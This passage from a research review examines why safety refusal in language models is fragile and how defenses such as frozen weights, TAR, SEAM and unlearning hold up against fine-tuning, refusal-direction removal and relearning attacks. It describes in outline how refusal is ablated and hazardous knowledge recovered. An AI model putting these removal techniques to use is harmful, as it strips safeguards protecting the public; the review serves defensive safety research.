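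The different kinds of refusal therefore share a component, which is the bottleneck. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations into simpler features, they found a small core that many kinds of refusal use and a long tail of features that shape the style of particular ones. The direction from general safety refusals doesn't fit this well, since it removed only 2 to 14% of refusals in the shared pool, although in another test erasing it collapsed refusal on several sets of harmful requests.

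Some models may have real backups too. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed.

A model can have a bottleneck in its directions without having one in its neurons. When Liu and colleagues switched off the most important neurons, the model's preference for refusing over agreeing fell by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in two smaller Llama and Gemma models, but did not change in Gemma-2-9B. Yet Joad and colleagues removed 81% of refusals from the same Gemma-2-9B model by erasing one direction. The claim that safety is concentrated therefore holds well for refusal directions in the chat models tested so far. For neurons and weights, it holds in some models but not others, and there is much less evidence for safety behaviors other than refusal.

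### Freezing the critical weights

If refusal breaks because fine-tuning damages a few critical weights, protecting those weights should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores in the smaller Llama 2 model while fine-tuning it on a few harmless instructions from Alpaca. They call this fine-tuning an attack, and the table gives its success rate in percent.

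| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 10% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 29% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped with 10 examples but hardly at all with 50 or 100. Removing less than 3% of the weights had disabled refusal, but freezing two-thirds of the weights did not preserve it. The critical weights are therefore necessary for refusal, but keeping them intact is not enough to maintain it.

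Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the frozen weights. It could also weaken the signals that reach those weights, or strengthen the model's tendency to answer until it overrides the effect of those weights. All three would produce the same attack success rates, so the experiment doesn't show which one occurred.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of the base and chat weights of Qwen2.5-7B makes weakened signals plausible. Every change large enough to pass their threshold was in the attention weights, and none involved the 50 refusal neurons they had identified. Safety training had apparently taught the model to send harmful requests to refusal neurons that already existed in the base model. If so, later training could redirect those requests without changing the neurons, so freezing them would not prevent it.

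The case for a single point of control relies on Li and Kim's freezing experiment, which had a more encouraging result. Freezing about 72% of Llama 2's units during fine-tuning on Alpaca more than halved the rate of highly harmful answers afterward. Both teams used Alpaca, so the choice of dataset doesn't explain why their results differ.

The amount of damage probably explains why freezing weights worked in Li and Kim's test but failed in some of Wei and colleagues' tests. With nothing frozen, attack success reached 94% in Wei and colleagues' tests, compared with 16.1% in Li and Kim's. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because Li and Kim counted only answers that GPT-4 rated highly harmful, while Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase. But the results agree where the damage was milder. When Wei and colleagues used 10 examples, freezing 67% of the weights cut attack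 success from 53% to 23%, a reduction of more than half, as in Li and Kim's test. Li and Kim did not report a case as severe as the ones in which freezing failed.

In another hopeful result, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that protecting the safety-critical weights kept the loss of safety within 1% after 1,000 steps of instruction tuning. Like Li and Kim's experiment, this test resembles a business adapting a model for its own use. An attacker could instead choose harmful examples and keep training until the model stopped refusing. Freezing may therefore help against accidental damage, but these results give no reason to rely on it against a determined attacker.

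### Other explanations for the fragility

There is good evidence that concentration makes safety behaviors fragile under ablation. Refusal fails when researchers remove the few weights or the one direction it depends on, and it survives such removal much more often after fail-closed training, which spreads it over more directions. The evidence that concentration causes fragility under retraining is much weaker, because retraining can still break the behavior when the concentrated part is protected.

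Retraining may succeed for other reasons. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews several, including that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. If that is the weak point, a developer should protect those words instead of particular weights. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that does this by limiting how much the model's predictions can change at the start of an answer.

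Another explanation is that safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a theoretical analysis by Ji and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuning undermines a behavior more easily if the model learned it from a smaller dataset. Further training would therefore pull the model back toward its pretrained behavior, and refusal could disappear quickly even if it were spread over the whole network.

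These explanations can all be true together. Brief safety training might produce refusals that are shallow in the text, concentrated in the network and easy to overwrite, without any one of these causing the others. To isolate the effect of concentration, researchers would have to vary how concentrated refusal is while keeping the amount of safety training the same, and then retrain the models.

### Does it matter when a model learns safety?

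To explain where concentration comes from, Liu and colleagues searched for critical neurons behind eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B and switched off the top 50 for each. This weakened the model's tendency to refuse by 64% and to correct a user's false claim by 80%. It had no effect on the other six behaviors, which included recalling facts, choosing between English and Chinese, and recognizing mathematics.

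They attribute the difference to late training, which opposes habits from pretraining in the first two cases but not in the other six. A pretrained model tends to go along with what the user wants. Later training counters this tendency through a few neurons, so the habit returns when those neurons are turned off. The other six behaviors come from pretraining and rely on attention spread across the network.

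This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on a comparison of two behaviors with six others in one model, and Liu and colleagues say that opposition to pretraining alone is not enough to produce a concentrated group of neurons. Their method also cannot detect concentration in attention. They cite Zhou and colleagues (2025), who raised attack success on Llama 2 from 4% to 64% by disabling a single attention head. Differences between training recipes also seem to matter. Across five Qwen models, the last layer's share of the signal varied widely and did not follow model size.

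Models already have some tendency to refuse before late training. On Liu and colleagues' scale comparing refusal words with agreement words, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward refusal with a score of about 4, and later training raised it to about 16. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* also reports that safety neurons are already common in base models. Safety training may therefore mostly strengthen a weak tendency left by pretraining.

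Ablation results from Qwen3-4B suggest that safety learned earlier in training could be harder to remove. Liu and colleagues found that stock refusals disappeared when they ablated 50 neurons, but warnings about harm persisted even when they ablated 500. Fact-based arguments against a harmful request persisted through every ablation they tried. They attribute the warnings and arguments to pretraining, but they inferred this from the finished model. They did not train a version without those early influences, so later training may also have contributed.

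Developers could deliberately teach safety during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding regular reflection on safety at that stage, on the grounds that safety training added afterward is shallow. This goes further than filtering out toxic text, which reduces the number of bad examples a model sees but doesn't necessarily teach it to object to them. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, such filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

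Researchers could test whether timing matters by training two copies of a model on the same safety examples, one during pretraining and the other afterward, then comparing how well refusal survives ablation and retraining. Both copies would have to see the same number of safety examples, because otherwise sturdier refusal in the first copy might only reflect more safety training, as the analysis by Ji and colleagues would predict.

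## Does redundancy survive an attacker who can retrain the model?

Redundant refusal holds up well against attack prompts and suppression of the refusal direction. Neither attack changes the weights, so any refusal pathway it misses keeps working. But fine-tuning can adjust every weight toward producing harmful answers. It can weaken all the pathways together, or strengthen the model's tendency to answer until no pathway can stop it.

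### Retraining as a shared cause of failure

A toy model shows the difference. Suppose each pathway adds a signal r to a running total, and the model refuses when the total exceeds its tendency to comply, c:

refuse if r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ > c

Refusal is redundant if each refusal direction is strong enough by itself to outweigh the model's tendency to comply. If an attacker suppresses one direction, the others still produce a refusal. But if the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, each training step can weaken every direction and strengthen the tendency to comply.

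This is the shared cause from the opening calculation. If s is the probability that one cause disables every pathway, and p is the probability that a pathway fails on its own, then

P(refusal fails) = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

The opening calculation set s, the chance that a shared cause disables every pathway, at 0.2, and p, the chance that each pathway fails on its own, at 0.5. If the shared cause is retraining and it succeeds nine times in ten, s rises to 0.9, and refusal fails 90.3% of the time with five pathways and 90.0% with ten. Extra pathways prevent only the failures that occur when retraining doesn't succeed, and with five pathways those are already just 0.3% of cases.

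The objection is strong but not conclusive, because redundancy might still slow retraining. If fine-tuning weakens all the pathways at once, the attack takes about as long as weakening the most resistant one. But some pathways may stay dormant until others fail, as the "hydra" features seem to. Fine-tuning has little effect on a pathway that is inactive on the training examples, so an attacker might have to weaken dormant pathways one after another, which would take longer the more of them there were. Raising c would avoid much of that work.

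Coalson and Hong did not test fail-closed alignment against retraining, so the best available evidence comes from related defenses.

### Twenty-one models under nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defenses under the same nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as a business might; six fine-tune it on harmful answers; and one disturbs its activations without changing the weights.

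For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost ability. In one case, searching without that limit cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test of knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

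All 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Averaged across the models, the six harmful fine-tuning attacks each scored between 0.76 and 0.84. Some small models scored lower, mainly because their answers were poorer rather than because they refused more often. In a smaller test of larger models, fine-tuning on harmful answers raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's to 0.93.

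Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most relevant to redundancy is the one trained with ReFAT, which teaches a model to refuse while its refusal direction is suppressed. After harmful tampering, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful requests. The models defended with ReFAT and three other methods refused about 9 to 13%, so any backup ReFAT had created did not survive retraining.

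Coalson and Hong had trouble reproducing ReFAT, but that cannot explain this result, because Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that ReFAT's developers released. A more serious reservation is that fail-closed training may produce sturdier backups, since ReFAT suppresses only one direction at a time.

The other three defenses included latent adversarial training, which nearly matched fail-closed training against attack prompts, and circuit breakers, which turn harmful answers into nonsense instead of refusals. These defenses can work well against prompts, but that is weak evidence of how well they will withstand retraining.

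RSN-Tune does almost the opposite of adding redundancy. It finds neurons that are consistently active on harmful requests, excludes those that general tasks also need, and trains the rest to refuse. Separating safety from other functions should protect it when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. In TamperBench, the average harmfulness of RSN-Tune models after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

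This is weak evidence against separating safety neurons, because RSN-Tune was designed to withstand harmless fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues could not confirm even that benefit with either their own version or the original code. Still, neither backup pathways nor separate safety neurons gave noticeable protection against a determined attacker.

Some defenses did help against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data with 2% harmful examples. Booster, a defense that reduces how much an attacker gains from a single step of harmful fine-tuning, cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of this attack, every model with Booster scored at least 0.82. Such a defense could help a company that screens its customers' data and limits how long they can train, but it would not protect open weights.

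### Training against a simulated attacker

If retraining is the shared cause, a developer can train the model to withstand retraining itself. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method for this called tampering attack resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats three steps:

1. In an inner loop, fine-tune a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps in the main tests.
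2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. In an outer loop, change the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving the model's other abilities.

The outer loop minimizes

loss = λ₁ × (harmfulness after the simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage to other abilities)

The two λ values set the balance between safety and usefulness. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take a lot of computation, so TAR takes the gradient at the attacked weights and uses it to update the original weights.

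The results depend heavily on how the first term measures harmfulness. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over many possible words worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

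They used TAR mainly to keep dangerous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct inaccessible. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, before and after fine-tuning attacks. The post-attack figures are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last column shows by how many percentage points TAR lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge lost |
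|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 12.6 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 7.5 |

TAR protected refusal much less well. Across five fine-tuning attacks, attack success averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers did worse than either, at 84.8%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

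### What later testers found

An average over many attacks can hide a weakness, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the biosecurity version of TAR by running three attacks from its original evaluation five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

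The original results all fell within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything, but the protection depended on chance. Qi and colleagues found that TAR made the attacker's training unstable in its first few steps, and they suspect this instability explains the failed attacks. When training stayed stable, the attacker reliably recovered the knowledge, so TAR had apparently made it harder to reach without removing it.

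TAR also did more damage than the first tests showed. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. The share of harmful requests it answered in one set also rose from 22.2% to 32.2%. A safeguard aimed at dangerous knowledge had therefore weakened refusal, so the two may be hard to combine.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims hundreds. The lower figure agrees with a review by Casper and colleagues. They note that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that other researchers have confirmed resistance to only around several hundred steps at best. Methods that resist longer attacks tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and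 fluency. Data filtering has also resisted longer attacks, but it has to happen before the model learns the material.

TamperBench found TAR slightly more effective. The released TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, nearly four times the undefended model's rate, and its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower. But even before an attack, it scored only 18% on the test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from badly formatted answers, but a more lenient grader raised the TAR model's score only to 24%. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others.

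TAR targets the shared cause of failure more directly than redundancy does, because it trains the model against retraining, the process that could disable every pathway. However, it covers only a small sample of possible attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest that a more varied sample might give broader protection, but they acknowledge that training applied this late may never deeply remove some knowledge.

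### Tying safety to general ability

The strongest reply to the retraining objection is to accept that an attacker can remove the safeguard and try to make the model useless afterward. Henderson and colleagues proposed such self-destructing models in 2023. They looked for weights from which a model could still learn harmless tasks but would struggle to learn harmful ones.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed a stronger version for language models, called SEAM. It relies on the relationship between two gradients, one calculated from harmful answers and the other from ordinary, harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small training step to reduce the model's error on harmful answers, its error on ordinary tasks changes by roughly

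change in ordinary error ≈ −learning rate × (harmful gradient · ordinary gradient)

The dot is the dot product, which is positive when the gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model until the gradients are opposed. The product is then negative, so the minus sign makes the change positive, which means each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

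Two other terms in the training objective support this trap. One teaches the model to refuse and keeps it stable. The other raises the model's starting error on harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more training steps and does more damage to the model. When Wang and colleagues left out the term that opposes the gradients, attacks no longer reduced general ability, so this term causes the collapse.

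In one test, researchers trained Llama 2 with SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and then attacked it using seven other categories. Stronger attacks changed the weights more at each step. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score, and ability is average accuracy on four general tests, both in percent.

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
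|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model stayed mostly safe under a weak attack, but a strong attack destroyed its general ability. When trained on legitimate tasks, it learned them about as well as the undefended model did. When harmful examples made up 20% of an otherwise harmless training set, harmfulness reached 76.6% in the undefended model but only 9.5% in the SEAM model, which kept its general ability.

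Wang and colleagues report that the defense also held against attacks meant to get around the trap, including one that trained on ordinary tasks at the same time. They acknowledge that attackers might find better ways to preserve the model's abilities, and they have not tested very large models.

TamperBench did not include SEAM, but it included a related method, self-degraded defense (SDD). SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that training it to give real answers should also damage its other abilities. In a small test, Hossain and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning on 50 or 100 examples caused this damage. But in the full benchmark, the average harmfulness score under malicious attack was within 0.04 of the score without SDD on two models. Because the benchmark excludes attacks that reduce the model's ability by more than 10%, the search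 must have found settings that removed refusal without triggering the intended damage.

### Attacks that need no retraining

TAR and SEAM are built on the assumption that an attacker must train the model to make it harmful. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested them against attackers who do not fine-tune and instead edit out the refusal direction or supply the opening of a harmful answer. Both attacks are well known, but researchers had not systematically tried them on these defenses.

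On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, editing out the refusal direction raised attack success from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. The 73% and 26% figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the edit worked, so they overstate what one edit can do. With a single variation chosen in advance, attack success was 58% with SEAM and 6% with TAR.

The SEAM model did not self-destruct under this attack. One such edit lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 63.0% to 61.5%. SEAM ties general ability to the weight changes that fine-tuning normally makes, so an attacker who removes refusal through different changes can avoid triggering the self-destruction.

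Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART removes the refusal direction at the layer where its removal would help an attacker most, then trains the model to be worse at producing harmful text when that direction is missing. ART can be used alone or added to another defense. The table shows attack success in percent from a separate test that also included fine-tuning.

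| Defense | Fine-tuning | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67 |

The row for ART alone is the most relevant to redundancy. Training against removal of the refusal direction made that attack much less successful but did not protect against fine-tuning, which agrees with the result for ReFAT in TamperBench. ART is an imperfect test of redundancy, though, because it mainly suppresses harmful text and may not create a second way to refuse. On a small Gemma model with no other defense, it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11%.

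SEAM did much worse against fine-tuning here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version on different data, which may explain some of the difference. The model gave harmful answers to 73% of requests, which would be unlikely if it had collapsed into nonsense, so the trap seems not to have worked in this set-up. The figures for TAR also vary, from 26% in the main test of direction removal to 83% in this one.

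### Is self-destruction a form of redundancy?

A redundant model keeps refusing when some pathways fail, but a self-destructing model can stop refusing entirely and still be safe if it loses its ability to help at the same time. In the shared-cause formula, redundancy reduces pⁿ, while self-destruction leaves s unchanged and makes the failure less useful to the attacker.

Self-destruction is therefore better described as coupling, because it ties a safety behavior to something an attacker wants to keep. It resembles the other way to fail closed, in which a model depends on a single part for both refusal and useful answers. A model can have both coupling and redundancy. Fail-closed training may have created some coupling as a side effect, since disabling enough neurons to stop refusal also greatly reduced the models' accuracy.

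Coupling can also make dangerous capabilities harder to remove. If harmful answers and general ability depend on each other, removing the knowledge behind those answers may damage the rest of the model. SEAM couples them only for training that makes the model more harmful, so it may not interfere with unlearning, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### A test for fail-closed models

Coalson and Hong have published their code, so other researchers could run the missing experiment. They would need at least three versions of the same model: the original, a fail-closed version, and the control in which each round of training suppressed only the newest refusal direction. The control has had a similar amount of safety training but lacks working backups, so if the fail-closed version resisted retraining better than the control, the backups would be the likely reason.

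The researchers would then fine-tune every version on harmful answers, search over training settings as TamperBench does, and repeat each attack with several random seeds. They should measure how many training steps and examples each attack needs to bring the model to a given level of harmfulness without reducing its general ability by more than a set amount. A single score after a fixed attack could miss a real delay in reaching that level.

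Varying the number of fail-closed rounds would show whether redundancy causes any such delay. If fine-tuning weakens all the pathways at once, the attacker should need about the same amount of fine-tuning however many there are. If it has to weaken them one at a time, the amount needed should rise with each round that adds a working pathway.

Recording activity along the refusal directions during the attack would help explain the result. If all the directions fade together, retraining is a shared cause of their failure, and a developer could try adding simulated fine-tuning to each round. This idea has slight support, since TAR and ART combined resisted fine-tuning better than either defense alone. If the directions stay active while the model answers anyway, something else is overriding them, and adding more pathways of the same kind would probably not help.

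The results for ReFAT and ART make a large benefit from redundancy unlikely, and a small benefit would do little to protect open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A delay of a few hundred steps could matter more in a fine-tuning service, where the company running it limits how long customers can train, or when a business fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and isn't trying to remove its refusals.

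## Can a dangerous capability be cut out after the model has learned it?

If retraining can strip away a model's refusals, a developer would rather the model had no dangerous knowledge at all. Data filtering and modular pretraining can keep much of that knowledge out, but only in a model trained from scratch. For a finished model, the developer has to use unlearning, which changes the trained weights so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge.

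Pretraining leaves no record of where a model stores what it learns. The model may store a dangerous fact in several places, so deleting one copy leaves the others. The weights that store it may also be used for harmless subjects, so deleting them could make the model worse at ordinary biology or programming. Even when the model stops giving dangerous answers, it may still have the knowledge to produce them, as a model that refuses does.

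### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can make up for a missing part. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model complete 1,209 prompts with a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

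Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late layers that normally reduce the model's confidence in its top answer also reduced it less. These two effects were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer. If a middle layer normally added 10 points to the answer's score, disabling it would lower the score by only about 3.

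Backups like these are useful when they protect refusal, but they make it harder for a developer to remove knowledge. Someone searching for the layers that hold a dangerous fact will underrate the important ones, and the model may still produce the fact after losing one of them. Nobody had trained this model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that can work around the damage.

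When the researchers disabled layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from late layers suppressing the answer less, not from another source of the fact. The 70% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model holds a second copy of most facts. The researchers also disabled only one layer at a time, so removing several together might prevent the compensation.

### Unlearning by scrambling activations

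Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model until it fails on dangerous material, rather than trying to find and delete the part responsible. Newer methods are usually compared with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge.

RMU uses one set of dangerous text and one set of ordinary text. It picks a layer and trains the model to reduce a loss with two terms:

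loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on dangerous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

Here h is the activations at that layer in the model being trained, and h₀ is those in the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations on all dangerous text toward the same meaningless point, so later layers get little usable information from them. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

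An early version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations from an "expert" direction toward a "novice" one instead of toward a random one. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Probes trained on the activations did little better than guessing. On two test questions, an automated search for attack prompts got answers from a larger model in fewer than 50 steps before unlearning, but only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version.

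Li and colleagues took these results as signs that the method did more than mask the knowledge. But they updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, leaving the other weights unchanged. If later layers held some of the dangerous knowledge, it was still there, and the method had only cut those layers off from usable input.

The same tests showed that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap closely. The unlearned model kept its college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia, so the training didn't specify which parts of virology to keep. Harmless text on related subjects might have helped, but Li and colleagues found that the method worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the material being unlearned, because related text could teach that material again. They didn't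 try to unlearn chemistry, since they doubted that the safety gain would justify the loss of general ability.

### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Take the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed it, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those the method would have produced if the correct year had been 1949. In the language of information theory:

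I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
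2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest.

Retraining the model on some of the facts can't teach it the others, so if its accuracy on the held-out facts returns, they must still have been in the weights. Simply retraining a model on the forbidden subject is a less informative test, because recovered knowledge and newly learned knowledge look the same.

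Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 held out. They compared RMU with two other methods. One raises the model's error on the facts to forget while keeping its error on other text low, and the other trains the model on wrong answers. The measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

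For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's general accuracy by no more than 5%. This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still score about 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original accuracy above guessing. Either way, most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

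Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In one test, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, yet retraining still recovered much of the model's information about historical dates.

The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again mostly hid these facts rather than removed them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, which put accuracy not far above guessing. Late fine-tuning may store facts more superficially, making them easier to erase. Tests that use invented facts can therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on real virology.

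A high recovery rate proves that the facts were still there. They could still be there when the rate is low, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts would then not uncover the rest. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't measure a general skill such as programming.

### Why the knowledge comes back

In later work, too, unlearned knowledge returned easily. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 unrelated examples, which could not have taught the model virology. RMU was also the unlearning method that lasted only 13 million tokens in the tests by Shilov and colleagues.

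New methods keep improving on RMU's scores before any retraining. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports lower accuracy than RMU on WMDP biology and cybersecurity, with slightly better general knowledge. Such scores may be a poor measure of what remains in the weights. In tests on three models, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most forgotten knowledge to return after it. *BLADE* (2026) likewise reports that both its own method and an earlier one become less effective when researchers retrain the models on the forgotten material.

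However, a score can rise because retraining repairs general damage to the model, even if no hidden knowledge has returned. In one TRIAGE test, unlearning damaged a model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Retraining on the forgotten material raised that accuracy to 55%, so at least part of the apparent recovery came from repairing the damage.

One explanation for easy recovery is that unlearning may leave a model that fails on dangerous questions but would answer them again if its weights shifted slightly in almost any direction. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a remedy that trains the model to keep failing when its weights change slightly.

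*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) examines activations instead. Standard methods separate forbidden from ordinary material mainly along the few directions in which activations vary most. Retraining easily reverses that separation, but changes along the minor directions largely survive. When a method also separated the two kinds of material along minor directions, the model had markedly lower accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity after retraining. Both remedies make the knowledge harder to bring back, but this doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights.

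### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Even perfect unlearning would not be enough if it only changed the model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with three small language models:

- The first learned both English and Korean. The researchers then fine-tuned it to imitate a model that had never seen Korean, until the outputs of the two almost matched.
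- The second was the model that had never seen Korean.
- The third started from random weights and learned only by imitating the second.

When Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the others. The first and third had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs beforehand, so the difference between them came from their starting weights. The first model had kept its ability in Korean, although its outputs no longer showed it.

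Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning a capability first and then distilling the resulting model into a fresh network. The fresh network learns from the first model's outputs, which no longer show the suppressed capability.

The tests used RMU and two other unlearning methods to remove either Korean or multiplication and division from the teachers before distillation. The students always relearned the removed subject more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation needs no labels, so the developer has to label only the text used for unlearning, which was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in these tests.

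The quality of the student depends on how cleanly the teacher has unlearned. In the arithmetic test, the teacher was supposed to keep its ability to add and subtract, but RMU cut its accuracy on those tasks to 62%, while the best method left it at 80%. The RMU model's student was also less resistant to relearning.

The main drawback is cost, because the student has to train almost from scratch. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed a version that damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

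starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the student is the unlearned model. As α rises toward 1, the student retains less of the old network, needs more distillation to recover its useful abilities, and becomes harder to retrain on the forbidden subject. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60 to 80% of the computation.

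The results were weaker on real hazardous knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, distillation slowed relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity but lowered general knowledge by nearly 5 points, and rival methods reached a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A large developer could afford more, but these experiments did not show that the method works as well on a full-sized model as on the small ones.

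### Moving knowledge into new experts

Distillation avoids the old weights by building a new network. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead keep the finished model and try to move the dangerous knowledge into parts they can delete. Their method, REX (relocating into removable experts), is meant to give an existing model the kind of removable parts that gradient routing, selective gradient masking and GRAM build during pretraining.

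REX works on mixture-of-experts models. One of the three in the study, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 sub-networks, or experts, in each layer, and its router picks eight of them for each token. The method has five steps:

1. Add new experts. In each layer, count how often the router picks each expert for dangerous text and for general text. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and scale down the originals to weaken them.
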